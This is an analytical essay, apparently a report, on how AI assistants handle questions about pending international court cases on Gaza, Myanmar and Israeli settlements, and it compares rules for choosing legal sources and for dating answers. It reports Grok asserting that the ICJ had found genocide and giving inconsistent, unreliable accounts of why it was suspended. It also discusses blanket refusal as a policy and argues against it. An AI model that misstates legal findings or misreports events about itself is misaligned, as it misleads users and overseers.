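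The results for individual questions are the most useful for pending court cases. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and in 48% of those on whether Trump was starting a trade war. The figure was 18% for "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The study concludes that assistants struggle with stories whose facts change quickly. A court case that changes every few months moves more slowly than a trade war but faster than EU membership, so its error rate might also fall between theirs, but nobody has measured it.

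The assistants almost never declined to answer. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

The 45% figure needs care because the raters worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were supposed to use, and those organisations want more control over how AI companies use their work. The figure also includes answers that had correct facts but poor citations, so the 20% figure for accuracy is a better guide to how often users read something seriously wrong. The products have changed a lot since mid-2025, and the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the two BBC studies. The EBU and the BBC do not appear to have published a follow-up in 2026, so there is no comparable figure for current assistants.

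### When the headline and the article disagree

A search can mislead a model even when the page it finds contains the correct facts. The web address and first sentence of The Jewish Chronicle's report on the April 2025 ICC appeal ruling (The JC, 2025) both describe the case against Israel as frozen. Further down, the article explains that the warrants "remain active" and that the lower chamber must now consider Israel's objection. A model that receives only the headline and a short extract, as some search tools provide, will probably report a freeze.

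The article ends with a long quotation from Gideon Saar, Israel's foreign minister, who says that the court has no jurisdiction and that the warrants are "null and void". The JC clearly attributes this to him and reports Israel's position accurately. But a model that dropped the attribution when summarising the page would present one side's argument as the law. The article's own account of jurisdiction is also incomplete, because it mentions referral by the Security Council and acceptance by the state concerned but not the territorial rule behind the warrants.

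The second article, also from The JC, is about the European Parliament's decision to award the ICC its Sakharov Prize for human rights. According to its web address, Karim Khan resigned, but the text correctly reports that his removal "was voted in" and that he left in July 2026. Web addresses are a poor source for this because news sites often generate them from an early headline and don't update them when the text changes, although that may not be what happened here. The article also describes Khan's two deputies as "now sharing the post", whereas The Times of Israel calls one of them, Mame Mandiaye Niang, the interim chief prosecutor, and a search could return either description.

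### Grok's answers about Gaza

The best-known wrong answer about an ICJ case came from Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 11 August 2025, X, which xAI owns, briefly suspended Grok's account. When the account returned, it posted that the suspension had followed its statement that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza, which it said was "substantiated by ICJ findings" and by UN experts and human rights groups (quoted in Daily Sabah, *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post*, 2025).

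The ICJ had not found that Israel was committing genocide, and still has not. The claim about the United States had even less basis, because the US is not a party to South Africa's case. Human rights groups had accused Israel of genocide, so that part of the sentence had real sources. Grok's mistake was to list a court's interim orders alongside those groups' conclusions as if they were the same kind of finding.

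Grok's wording changed from post to post. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) quotes a post that relied on "ICJ rulings of plausible genocide", and adds that Grok had already called the war a genocide that March. Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025) reports that Grok later revised its answer to say that the ICJ had found a "plausible" risk of genocide but that intent was unproven. The revised answer was much more accurate, but it repeated the common misreading of what the ICJ's January 2024 order called plausible.

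Nobody outside the company can tell from these posts what caused the error. The January 2024 order was nineteen months old by then, so an early training cutoff probably doesn't explain it. Grok may have picked up the misreading from the many articles and posts that contain it, found it through a search, or followed the wording of users' questions.

Grok's explanations of its suspension were also unreliable. BOOM (2025), an Indian fact-checking site, collected several versions, one of which blamed reports by "pro-Israel users". X gave no official explanation, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), and Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error". The incident is therefore not proof that X punished Grok for its view of the war.

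A precise answer can still be wrong. DW's fact-checkers looked at Grok's answer about a widely shared photo of a girl begging for food in Gaza. In its answer, Grok described her as a Yazidi girl near Sinjar in Iraq on 10 August 2014, but both the place and the date were wrong.

### What has nobody tested?

These Gaza examples are individual answers that journalists noticed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Broader audits have not shown this either. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to geopolitical questions in 112 combinations of language and script, including Hebrew and Arabic. The comparison could show whether Israeli and Palestinian users get different answers, but the translations had only automatic checks, so some differences may come from the wording of the questions. It also compares languages rather than dates,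 so it cannot show whether an answer has kept up with a court case. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, the closest test on international law, checks whether models connect violations to the right legal sources.

Models are easier to test on statutes because databases list when each version was in force. *LexKairos* (2026), for instance, can test whether a model identifies the version of a law that applied on a given day by checking its answer against a known date. For pending cases and warrants, researchers would first have to build such a record from the courts' decisions.

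The Myanmar judgment allows an unusually clean test, because the answer to one simple question changed on a single day. Researchers could ask models whether the ICJ has held Myanmar responsible for genocide, with and without web search and in several languages, and repeat the test as new models appear. They could ask the same question about Israel as a control, since a model that had picked up only the news that the ICJ "found genocide" might wrongly apply it to Gaza.

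## Which legal source should a model follow while a question is open?

A model should follow a court that has answered the user's exact question, and should name that court. If no court has answered it, the model should set out the main positions and how much support each has. This approach borrows from five simpler rules that a developer might adopt. Each works poorly for at least one of three questions: whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, whether Israeli settlements are legal, and whether an ICC member must arrest Netanyahu.

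The table shows the answers each rule would produce in December 2026.

| Rule | Genocide in Gaza? | Are settlements legal? | Must an ICC member arrest Netanyahu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a final judgment | Undecided | Undecided, since no binding judgment exists | Undecided, since Israel's challenge to jurisdiction is open |
| Follow the best authority so far | No finding, but the ICJ has ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts | No, according to the ICJ | Yes, according to ICC judges |
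| Report the main positions | South Africa says yes and Israel says no | The ICJ and most states say no; Israel says yes | The ICC says yes; Israel and some ICC members say no |
| Follow the majority | Depends on whom one counts | No | Unclear, because members' practice is mixed |
| Decline to answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

### Wait for a final judgment

- Premise 1: Only a final judgment settles whether a state or a person broke the law.
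- Premise 2: A model should not assert that someone broke the law until the matter is settled.
- Conclusion: Until a final judgment arrives, a model should answer that the question is undecided.

This rule gives a sound answer on Gaza, where the ICJ has yet to rule on the merits. But genocide cases can take more than a decade, and models that report throughout that nothing has been decided favour whichever side benefits from the delay. That is usually the accused government, which can carry on in the meantime. It can also be the accuser, if the case is weak, because no court has yet rejected the accusation.

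The ICJ may never issue a binding judgment on Israeli settlements, because a state can take Israel to the court over them only if Israel has accepted its jurisdiction in some form.

A final judgment is also probably not the only way to settle a legal question. No international court has given a final judgment on whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Yet the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion as a breach of that ban by 141 votes to 5, and few lawyers outside Russia would hesitate to call it unlawful. A model that treated every legal question as open until a final judgment would have to say that the invasion's legality is still undecided.

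Defenders of the rule can reply that it only stops a model from giving a verdict, and that the model may still report the interim orders, the death toll and the conclusions of UN investigators. This is a good reply on Gaza, where the verdict depends on intent and the court has yet to weigh the full evidence. It doesn't work for Netanyahu, because an ICC member's duty to arrest him begins with the warrant, years before any verdict. A model that told a Dutch user nothing was settled until a trial ended would be misstating current law.

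### Follow the best authority so far

- Premise 1: Even without a final judgment, some legal statements carry more authority than others.
- Premise 2: The most authoritative statement available is the best guide to the law.
- Conclusion: A model should follow that statement, even if it is an advisory opinion, an interim order or a warrant.

The rule works well on settlements, where the ICJ ruled against Israel in 2024 by fourteen votes to one. It also gives a usable answer on arrest warrants, because ICC judges have already found that Hungary broke its duty to enforce one.

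On Gaza, however, it encourages people to treat an early statement as a verdict, and even professional journalists do this. *BBC accused of 'letting Jeremy Bowen get away with it'* (Shapiro, 2026) describes a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former BBC adviser. It listed Jeremy Bowen, the BBC's international editor, among several journalists who had wrongly reported that the ICJ found a "plausible case of genocide". In New Zealand, a television reporter told viewers that the court had called it plausible that genocide was happening. The country's broadcasting regulator did not uphold complaints from two people about the report (BSA, *Vincent & Smith and Television New Zealand Ltd*, 2024).

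The most authoritative legal source may address a different question from the one the user asked. The ICJ's order of January 2024 covers Israel's duties during the case but not whether Israel committed genocide. A model that therefore turned to the next-best source would reach a UN commission of inquiry, which concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide. But the commission is not a court and does not speak for the UN as a whole. It also required only "reasonable grounds" for its findings, a much lower standard of proof than the ICJ's.

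The rule therefore needs two limits. A model should follow only courts, and only on questions they have answered. With those limits, the rule gives the same answer on Gaza as waiting for the judgment would, and its answers on settlements and arrest are still better.

### Report the main positions without choosing

- Premise 1: A model that takes a side may be wrong, and it would repeat the error to a great many people.
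- Premise 2: Users can judge for themselves if they see the main positions fairly described.
- Conclusion: A model should describe the positions and leave the choice to the user.

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

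Two ICJ opinions, a Security Council resolution and most governments support the view that Israeli settlements are illegal. If a model gave this view and the opposing one equally long paragraphs, the reader would think that lawyers are evenly divided, even if both paragraphs were accurate.

A model should report how much support each position has as well as the arguments for it. A reader who learns that the judges voted fourteen to one can see how isolated the dissenter was and can still read her reasons. The imbalance is part of the legal record, so a model that hid it would be less neutral than one that reported it. Some people will still object that reporting the vote amounts to choosing a side, since most readers will agree with the majority.

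A developer also has to decide which positions are the "main" ones, though it can publish its criteria. On genocide, an answer could include the views of human rights groups, the German government, scholars on both sides or none of these.

### Follow most states or specialists

- Premise 1: States make international law together, and specialists study it for a living.
- Premise 2: A view that most of them share is more likely to be right than one that few of them share.
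- Conclusion: A model should follow the majority view.

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority deserves trust. If fifteen voters each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. If fourteen of them copy the fifteenth, every vote will be unanimous, but the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Governments at the UN vote with their allies, trade favours and give in to pressure, so 140 votes for a resolution represent far fewer than 140 independent opinions.

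In 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars resolved that Israel's conduct in Gaza met the legal definition of genocide. About 86% of voters were in favour, but only about 28% of members voted, so roughly a quarter of the membership backed the resolution. *The BBC’s rotten decision to repeat the grotesque genocide charge against Israel* (Sacerdoti, 2026) emphasises the low turnout and adds that a much larger group of experts rejected the claim. Both numbers are weak evidence of what specialists think, because members who didn't vote may have agreed with the resolution, and people who sign a counter-statement are self-selected. Many genocide scholars are historians or sociologists, and some use a broader definition than the Genocide Convention's.

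Counting how many states take each side gives no clear answer on Gaza, since several governments have said they will wait for the ICJ. It gives no clear answer on Netanyahu's arrest either, as Hungary did not arrest him and France suggested in November 2024 that he had immunity because Israel is not an ICC member.

Governments' votes can help to establish what a legal rule means, even when their motives are political. For example, governments that call settlements illegal help to establish what the Fourth Geneva Convention requires. But a majority vote among governments cannot show what Israeli commanders intended.

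### Decline to answer

- Premise 1: A wrong answer about a live conflict can do more harm than no answer.
- Premise 2: Models often get changing legal questions wrong.
- Conclusion: A model should decline to answer legal questions about live conflicts.

The tests on amended statutes and breaking news support the claim that models make mistakes. But refusing to answer also withholds facts that nobody disputes. For example, Israel agrees that the ICC's warrant for Netanyahu exists, since it has asked the court to withdraw it. A user who asks about the warrant and gets no answer may turn to a campaign website, which is unlikely to be more reliable than the model.

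In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Other companies also seem to reject refusal as a default, since the assistants in the European broadcasters' tests almost never refused a question.

Under a narrower version, the model would refuse only to give a verdict. That amounts to waiting for the judgment, and there is little to object to if the model also explains that the court has not ruled. Without that explanation, refusals look partisan. A model that answered about Myanmar but refused to answer about Israel would seem to be protecting Israel, when the real reason is that the ICJ has decided only the Myanmar case.

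### Are the courts neutral enough to rely on?

Giving courts this much weight assumes that they are fair, which Israel's government, among others, denies.

One complaint is that states never agreed to be judged. It is weakest on genocide, because Israel joined the Genocide Convention without a reservation to Article IX, the clause on the ICJ's jurisdiction. It is stronger on settlements, because Israel did not agree to let the ICJ settle that dispute, and the General Assembly instead asked the court for advisory opinions. The court has accepted since 1975 that it should not use an advisory opinion to get around a state's lack of consent, but in 2004 and 2024 it decided that the matter concerned the UN as a whole. Critics can fairly call that convenient. Still, a lack of consent affects whether the court can bind Israel and doesn't show that the court misread the law. On Netanyahu's arrest,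 a model should mention consent because it is central to a jurisdiction dispute that ICC judges have not yet resolved.

Another complaint is about how judges are elected. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect ICJ judges to nine-year terms, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. After the election of five judges in November 2026, Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the UN, wrote that the result "casts a heavy shadow" on the court's ability to judge Israel without bias. JNS's *Danon questions ICJ impartiality after election of judges with anti-Israel records* (2026) identifies the two judges whose records drew the objection. Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan had accused Israel at the UN in October 2023 of war crimes and ethnic cleansing, and Phoebe Okowa of Kenya had represented Namibia in the 2024 advisory proceedings on Israel's policies.

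This is a reasonable worry. In many countries, a judge with a similar record would face a request to step aside. Israel objected to an Egyptian judge, Nabil Elaraby, on comparable grounds in 2004, and the ICJ rejected the objection by thirteen votes to one. But how much two judges matter depends on the margin. The settlements ruling, decided fourteen to one, would have passed without them. The nine-to-six finding on Myanmar would have failed if two judges in the majority had switched sides, and a ruling on genocide in Gaza could be just as close.

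Judges on national supreme courts often disagree, so a divided vote is not in itself evidence of politics. Divisions that follow the interests of the judges' governments would be more worrying, and there is some evidence of them. In a statistical study of ICJ votes published in 2005, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour their own countries and countries about as rich as theirs. There are exceptions, such as Aharon Barak, who voted for two of the measures against Israel, his own country, in January 2024. A model should report the vote along with the ruling, so that users can see how far the judges agreed.

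Selective enforcement is the most serious of these complaints, because courts can rule only where they have jurisdiction. In 2020 ICC prosecutors declined to investigate alleged genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, because the alleged acts took place in China, which is not a member. China has also opted out of Article IX of the Genocide Convention, so the ICJ cannot hear the question under that convention without China's agreement. A model that followed courts would have a good deal to report about Israel and Myanmar and almost nothing about China. Users could easily infer that China had done nothing comparable. To prevent this, the model should explain why no court has ruled, at least when someone asks it to compare countries.

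None of this gives a developer an alternative to the courts. Without them, it would have to rely on its own staff's opinions or on whatever the model absorbed in training. The ICJ publishes its reasons and dissents, which lawyers around the world scrutinize, but outsiders can't examine a company's unpublished view of the settlements. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not want to rule on moral questions at large, which gives it a reason of its own to be cautious here.

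This argument for an imperfect public source is persuasive, but choosing the ICJ over, say, the US State Department is also a developer's private judgment. A source can also be better than a company's opinion and still be wrong. The argument justifies citing a court by name and reporting its vote, but not treating its view as beyond criticism.

### What do developers tell their models?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for contested topics, and both sets of rules are closest to reporting the main positions.

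OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its description of human rights as paramount to OpenAI's mission is a commitment about the company's conduct and does not tell a model which court to follow. The section "Assume an objective point of view", which TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* discusses, is more relevant. In the February 2025 edition, it told the model to describe significant views fairly and to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. On settlements, this would give the ICJ's view much more room than Israel's. OpenAI has also written that ChatGPT should be objective by default and help users explore several perspectives instead of offering a single answer.

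OpenAI tests its models for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The bias it found often took the form of personal opinions, charged language or "asymmetric coverage". Penalizing asymmetric coverage could conflict with giving each position attention in proportion to its support. On settlements, an answer that accurately reflected a fourteen-to-one vote would cover the two sides unequally, and a careless grader might mark it down.

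Under the edition of Anthropic's constitution online in June 2026, Claude should be even-handed on political topics by default. It should use neutral terms, avoid unsolicited political opinions, represent multiple perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and be accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic put similar guidelines into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic restated the aim of comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

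The condition about consensus mentions empirical and moral agreement but not legal agreement. People disagree morally and politically about settlements, while international lawyers mostly agree on the law, so the passage could support either a balanced answer or a plain one. Neutral wording is also hard to find. Some supporters of Israel consider "occupied territory" loaded, but the ICJ and Israel's own Supreme Court both use the concept. "Genocide" is the name of a crime, and no milder word means the same thing.

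Other parts of the constitution limit how much Claude should balance opposing views. They treat selective emphasis and misleading implication as deception even when every sentence is true, so Claude could not write two equal paragraphs on settlements if they left a false impression. Under the constitution, Claude's confidence should also match the evidence even if that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, so Claude could report what the ICJ held and still point out a weakness in its reasoning.

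Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but its constitution allows for clear rules when mistakes have serious consequences, when judgment may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. This supports a fixed order of legal sources for questions about live conflicts, because governments and campaigners have strong reasons to push a model towards their own account.

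A business that builds a product on Claude can change some of these defaults. The constitution gives the example of a debate-practice service that asks for one-sided arguments instead of balanced perspectives.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher for even-handedness than GPT-5 and Llama 4 in a 2025 test, and about the same as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, designed and ran the test, so the ranking should be treated with some caution.

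### How do Wikipedia and the BBC use the word "genocide"?

Wikipedia and the BBC both have neutrality rules, but Wikipedia's English-language article calls the events in Gaza a genocide in its own voice, while the BBC expects its journalists to attribute the word to someone else.

In 2024, after months of debate and a vote, Wikipedia editors renamed the article "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" to "Gaza genocide". Ynetnews' *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* reports that supporters of the new title argued that it reflected a broad academic consensus, citing Holocaust historians, genocide scholars and legal experts.

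On 2 November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, objected to the site's "Gaza genocide" article on its discussion page. Administrators had already locked the article against editing because of disputes about its neutrality, according to Gizmodo. The article described "the ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction" of the Palestinian people without attributing the claim to anyone. Wales thought this broke the site's neutrality policy because the accusation is "highly contested", as Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports. He wanted the article to open by reporting that governments, organisations and legal bodies have both made and rejected the accusation. He also wrote that neutrality was "non-negotiable" and that a consensus of editors could not override it, according to Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over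 ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*.

Both sides could appeal to the same policy. Under it, editors should weight views by their prominence in reliable sources, which helps those who cite the specialists. They should also avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts, which helps Wales. The dispute is over whose disagreement makes a claim seriously contested. The editors have a fair case if only genocide scholars count, but Wales is right if governments and international lawyers count too. His view seems better because "genocide" names a crime now before a court. He could not impose it, however, and a year later the article still opened with the same claim.

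This dispute among editors matters for AI models because, as Semafor points out, chatbots get a large share of their information from Wikipedia. A model that calls the war a genocide may be repeating the Wikipedia article, in which case their agreement is not extra evidence that the description is correct.

The BBC's approach is closer to waiting for the judgment. Novara Media's *BBC Exec Downplayed Israel ‘Plausible Genocide’ Ruling to Dismayed Colleagues* (2025) quotes an email in which Jonathan Munro, a BBC News executive, told staff that the ICJ was still assessing whether Israel had committed genocide and that this "could take years". He added that the court had stopped short of telling Israel to halt the war. Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, accepts that this was correct as far as it went but notes that the court later made further demands. Those included the order about Rafah,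 so the email shows how easily someone waiting for a verdict can leave out what a court has already ordered.

Two incidents in 2026 tested the BBC's rule. In August, its US special correspondent, Katty Kay, referred to "the genocide that is being committed there" on a podcast made by another company. Wood (2026) reports in *BBC admits Katty Kay broke impartiality rules with 'genocide' comments* that a listener complained and the BBC accepted that the remark fell short of its standards. The BBC explained that Kay had meant to attribute the description to certain Democrats but had not done so clearly; a few words of attribution would have made the sentence acceptable.

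In October, Jeremy Bowen told a theatre audience in Glasgow that it was clear to him that "what is happening is a genocide". Only an edited clip is public. Richard Burgess, the BBC's director of news content, told staff that Bowen had given much more context at the event. Burgess said Bowen had explained that Israel denies the accusation, that a legal ruling is still pending and that the BBC "cannot be judge and jury", Shapiro reports. Critics wanted a full investigation because the BBC's guidelines warn journalists against publicly giving personal opinions on controversial matters.

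The BBC's attribution rule has satisfied neither side, mainly because it doesn't determine which facts go into a report. Sacerdoti complains that the BBC mentioned the genocide scholars' resolution on the anniversary of the Hamas attack but ignored the experts who rejected it. *On International Law*, by Caabu, a British group that promotes understanding of the Arab world, argues that the BBC gave too little prominence to the ICJ's January 2024 order. It also objects that coverage of a visit by Netanyahu to Washington left out the ICC warrants.

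Stephen Sackur, a long-serving BBC journalist, made a similar criticism in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sackur slams BBC*. He pointed out that reports carrying the Israeli army's denials did not mention that Netanyahu is wanted by the ICC. The Turkish newspaper's own summary calls Netanyahu an "ICC-wanted war criminal", although no court has convicted him.

An AI model that attributes every claim could fail in the same way. It might correctly report that Israel denies genocide without mentioning the interim orders, or list the UN bodies that allege genocide without saying that the ICJ has yet to decide. Unlike a television viewer, a user can ask a follow-up question, but is unlikely to unless they suspect that something is missing.

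## How should a model word an answer that may already be out of date?

A model should give the best answer it has, put dates on the parts that could have changed, and tell the user what to check. It should not attach the same warning to everything, because what a court did on a given day will stay true. A model can work out what needs a warning in five steps:

1. Split the question into dated facts, current statuses and legal conclusions.
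2. If the answer depends on a current status, search for the latest act of the court or government, which may not be in the latest article.
3. Name the body that acted, what it did and when.
4. Say what that body has not decided, if the user could easily assume that it has.
5. Give the date of the model's own information only if a later event could have changed the answer.

An answer to "Is Netanyahu a wanted war criminal?" needs all three kinds of statement. In December 2026, a model with search could reply, "ICC judges issued a warrant for his arrest on 21 November 2024 for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. The warrant was still in force in November 2026, but no court has convicted him."

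The first step, recognizing that an answer may be out of date, is harder than it looks. *Shared Doubt* (2026) uses an AI model to pick out questions whose answers go out of date. Its instructions give "who is the prime minister of japan" as a time-sensitive question and "when was the berlin wall built" as a stable one. "Has the ICJ ever found that a state committed genocide?" asks about the past, like the Berlin Wall question, but its correct answer changed in November 2026. Words such as "ever", "yet", "still" and "only" are a good sign that an answer depends on the date.

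### "Has the ICJ ever found that a state committed genocide?"

The table gives answers from a model whose training data ends in mid-2025, from the same model with web search, and from a model trained after the Myanmar judgment. The first two answers respond to a user asking in December 2026.

| Model | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 cutoff, no search | "Not as far as I know. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it. My information ends in mid-2025, when a genocide case against Myanmar was pending, so check whether the court has ruled." | "No. The ICJ has never held a state responsible for committing genocide." |
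| Mid-2025 cutoff, with search | "Yes, once. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. It has not yet decided South Africa's case against Israel." | "No. The court's only finding of genocide concerns Srebrenica, and it did not hold Serbia responsible for committing it." |
| Trained after the judgment, no search | "Yes. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya in 2017." | "It appears so, but my information may be out of date and court rulings can change. Please consult a lawyer." |

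Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, which is too early to include the International Court of Justice's judgment in the Myanmar genocide case but late enough to include reports that one was coming. CNN's *Myanmar genocide case can go ahead, top UN court rules* (2022) reported that the judges would go on to the merits and that this would take years. An answer that mentions the pending case is still wrong in December 2026, but it tells the user which case could have changed it. The user can then look up "Myanmar ICJ ruling" in seconds, whereas "my information may be outdated" gives them nothing to search for.

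The bad answer in the second row comes from an old article that the search returned. The good answer mentions Israel because some users will have seen headlines about the ICJ and genocide and assumed they were about Gaza. The model has to choose such additions carefully. Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* discusses what the judgment could mean for Ukraine's case against Russia and South Africa's case against Israel, and correctly notes that the judgment does not establish Russian responsibility for genocide. But a model that listed the two cases together as undecided would wrongly suggest that the ICJ is deciding whether Russia committed genocide.

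The third answer needs no warning about its date, because the answer to whether something has ever happened can't change from yes to no, and the judgment is final. But the model should leave out the word "once", because the ICJ may have held another state responsible since the model's training ended. It should also leave out the sentence about Israel unless the user asks about Israel, since without search that sentence would need a date.

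If the user goes on to ask what Myanmar owes the Rohingya, the model is again describing a current status. The Rio Times handled this well in its report on the judgment. It said its facts were correct as of 10:00 GMT on 21 November 2026, and explained that the finding of genocide was final but the payments were still to be set.

### "Does the US consider settlements illegal?"

This question has had four different best answers since 2018. For the table, we assume that a user asks it on each date listed and that the model has current information.

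| Date | Good answer | Bad answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "Its formal legal opinion, from 1978, is that they are inconsistent with international law. Secretary of State John Kerry endorsed that conclusion in December 2016, and the Trump administration has not announced a different one." | "Yes. The US voted for a UN resolution in 2016 that declared them illegal." | The US abstained |
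| 2020 | "Not as a general rule. In November 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that they are 'not per se inconsistent with international law'. He took no view on individual settlements." | "No. The US declared the settlements legal in 2019." | Pompeo's statement was narrower |
| March 2024 | "Yes, at least new ones. On 23 February 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken called them inconsistent with international law." | "No. The US dropped that view in 2019." | It was correct until 23 February |
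| December 2026 | "Apparently not. The latest clear statement I found is from August 2025, when Ambassador Mike Huckabee said that the administration does not think they violate international law." | "Yes. President Trump opposes settlement expansion." | It treats a policy as a legal view |

Each good answer names an official, which helps the user judge how much weight to give the statement. "The US considers settlements lawful" would hide that the latest evidence is one ambassador's remark. The word "apparently" is useful here because the government's position is itself uncertain. Even a model with perfect search results could not find a recent statement if the government hasn't made one.

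In December 2026, the answers for the three past dates are still correct for questions about those dates. A model asked "What was the US position in March 2024?" can give the third answer in the past tense, with no warning about its cutoff. It should not add Huckabee's view unless the user seems to want the current position.

None of these answers covers whether the settlements are lawful. If the user seems to want to know that, the model should add that the ICJ found them unlawful in its 2024 opinion. Otherwise the user could mistake one government's position for the law.

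### How quickly does an answer go out of date?

A rough calculation illustrates why some statuses need a warning sooner than others, though nobody has tested it on legal news.

Suppose a status changed k times in the past T years and will keep changing at that average rate, with each change independent of the others. If we divide the next t years into n short periods, the chance of a change in any one period is about kt/(nT), so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − kt/(nT))ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−kt/T).

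ICC judges gave four main rulings on Israel's objections in the two years after they issued the warrants, in April, July, October and December 2025. With k = 4 and T = 2, the chance that a description of those proceedings is still complete after one year is exp(−2), or about 14%. The American position on settlements changed three times in the 46 years between the 1978 opinion and Blinken's statement, if Reagan's 1981 remark counts. The same chance for a description of that position is exp(−3/46), or about 94%.

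These numbers depend heavily on choices that the formula doesn't make:

| Status | What counts as a change | Period | Changes | Chance of no change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's objections at the ICC | Main rulings | November 2024 to November 2026 | 4 in 2 years | 14% |
| Israel's objections at the ICC | Main rulings | 2025 only | 4 in 1 year | 2% |
| Warrant for Netanyahu | Withdrawal or annulment | November 2024 to November 2026 | 0 in 2 years | 100% |
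| US view of settlements | Reagan's remark and two reversals | April 1978 to February 2024 | 3 in 46 years | 94% |
| US view of settlements | Reversals of the legal conclusion | 2017 to 2026 | 3 in 10 years | 74% |

The 100% estimate for the warrant is too high, because two years without a change don't prove that the judges will never withdraw it. A common correction is to treat every possible rate of change as equally likely before looking at the record. If nothing has changed in T years, the chance of no change in the next t years is then T/(T + t). For the warrant, with T = 2 and t = 1, that is about 67%. Estimates for the same court case can be 2%, 14%, 67% or 100%, depending on the question and the method.

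The assumption that changes are independent is also false, because courts follow timetables and governments change after elections. By this estimate, Blinken's statement had a 94% chance of surviving a year, and Huckabee contradicted it after eighteen months. In February 2024, a presidential election was already due that November, which was a much better warning than the rate.

A published timetable is especially useful for South Africa's case against Israel at the ICJ. Mail & Guardian reports that Israel's rejoinder is due on 22 May 2029. Even in December 2027, a model that knew only this date could say that the court had almost certainly not decided whether Israel committed genocide. It would be wrong only if something unusual happened, such as the court ending the case early. The deadline could move, but the court's changes have so far been delays. The rate of past orders is less useful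 here. The court has issued at least five in about three years, which would give only a 19% chance of a year without another, but none of the five decided the merits.

In the Myanmar case, by contrast, the judges heard the merits in January 2026, and a judgment normally follows within months. Even the corrected formula, which does not account for this, would have given a 99% chance of another year without the ICJ holding any state responsible for committing genocide, because it had not done so in the 75 years the Genocide Convention had been in force. Claude Opus 4.7 was still on offer in November 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) gives its reliable cutoff as the end of January 2026, just after the hearings. If its training data covered the hearings, the model had good reason to predict a ruling soon.

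In most cases, a model can therefore check whether a ruling, an election or a deadline was due between its cutoff and today's date, and add a warning if so, without calculating anything. It can fall back on a rate for unscheduled events, such as an ambassador's remark.

### What do developers tell models about events after the cutoff?

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page, includes the English text of the model's system prompt dated 9 November 2026. The prompt sets the model's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026 and instructs Claude to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. When a user asks about current news, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point to web search. If a user claims that something happened after May 2026, Claude should neither confirm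 nor deny it without a search.

Suppose a user tells Claude Opus 5, with search turned off, that the ICJ has just ruled against Myanmar. Replying "That's incorrect, the case is still pending" would break the rule and be wrong. Claude would help the user more, whether or not the claim is true, by saying that it can't confirm the ruling because its information ends in May 2026, when the judges had heard the case but not decided it. It could add that such a ruling would be the first of its kind.

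A model can decline to confirm or deny a claim and still say how likely it seems. If a user claimed that the ICJ had ruled in September 2026 that Israel was guilty of genocide, a model that knew the court's timetable could answer that it couldn't check the claim but that a ruling so early would be very surprising. If it said only that it couldn't check, it would give false claims about courts more credit than they deserve.

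The February and April 2026 versions of Claude's instructions in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) required it to "explicitly" direct people to web search whenever its knowledge could be superseded or incomplete. The November version is shorter and drops "explicitly", but it keeps two rules that are hard to combine. Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant, but it should also say so wherever its knowledge could be superseded. Almost any current status could be superseded, so the second rule, read literally, would leave the first with little effect.

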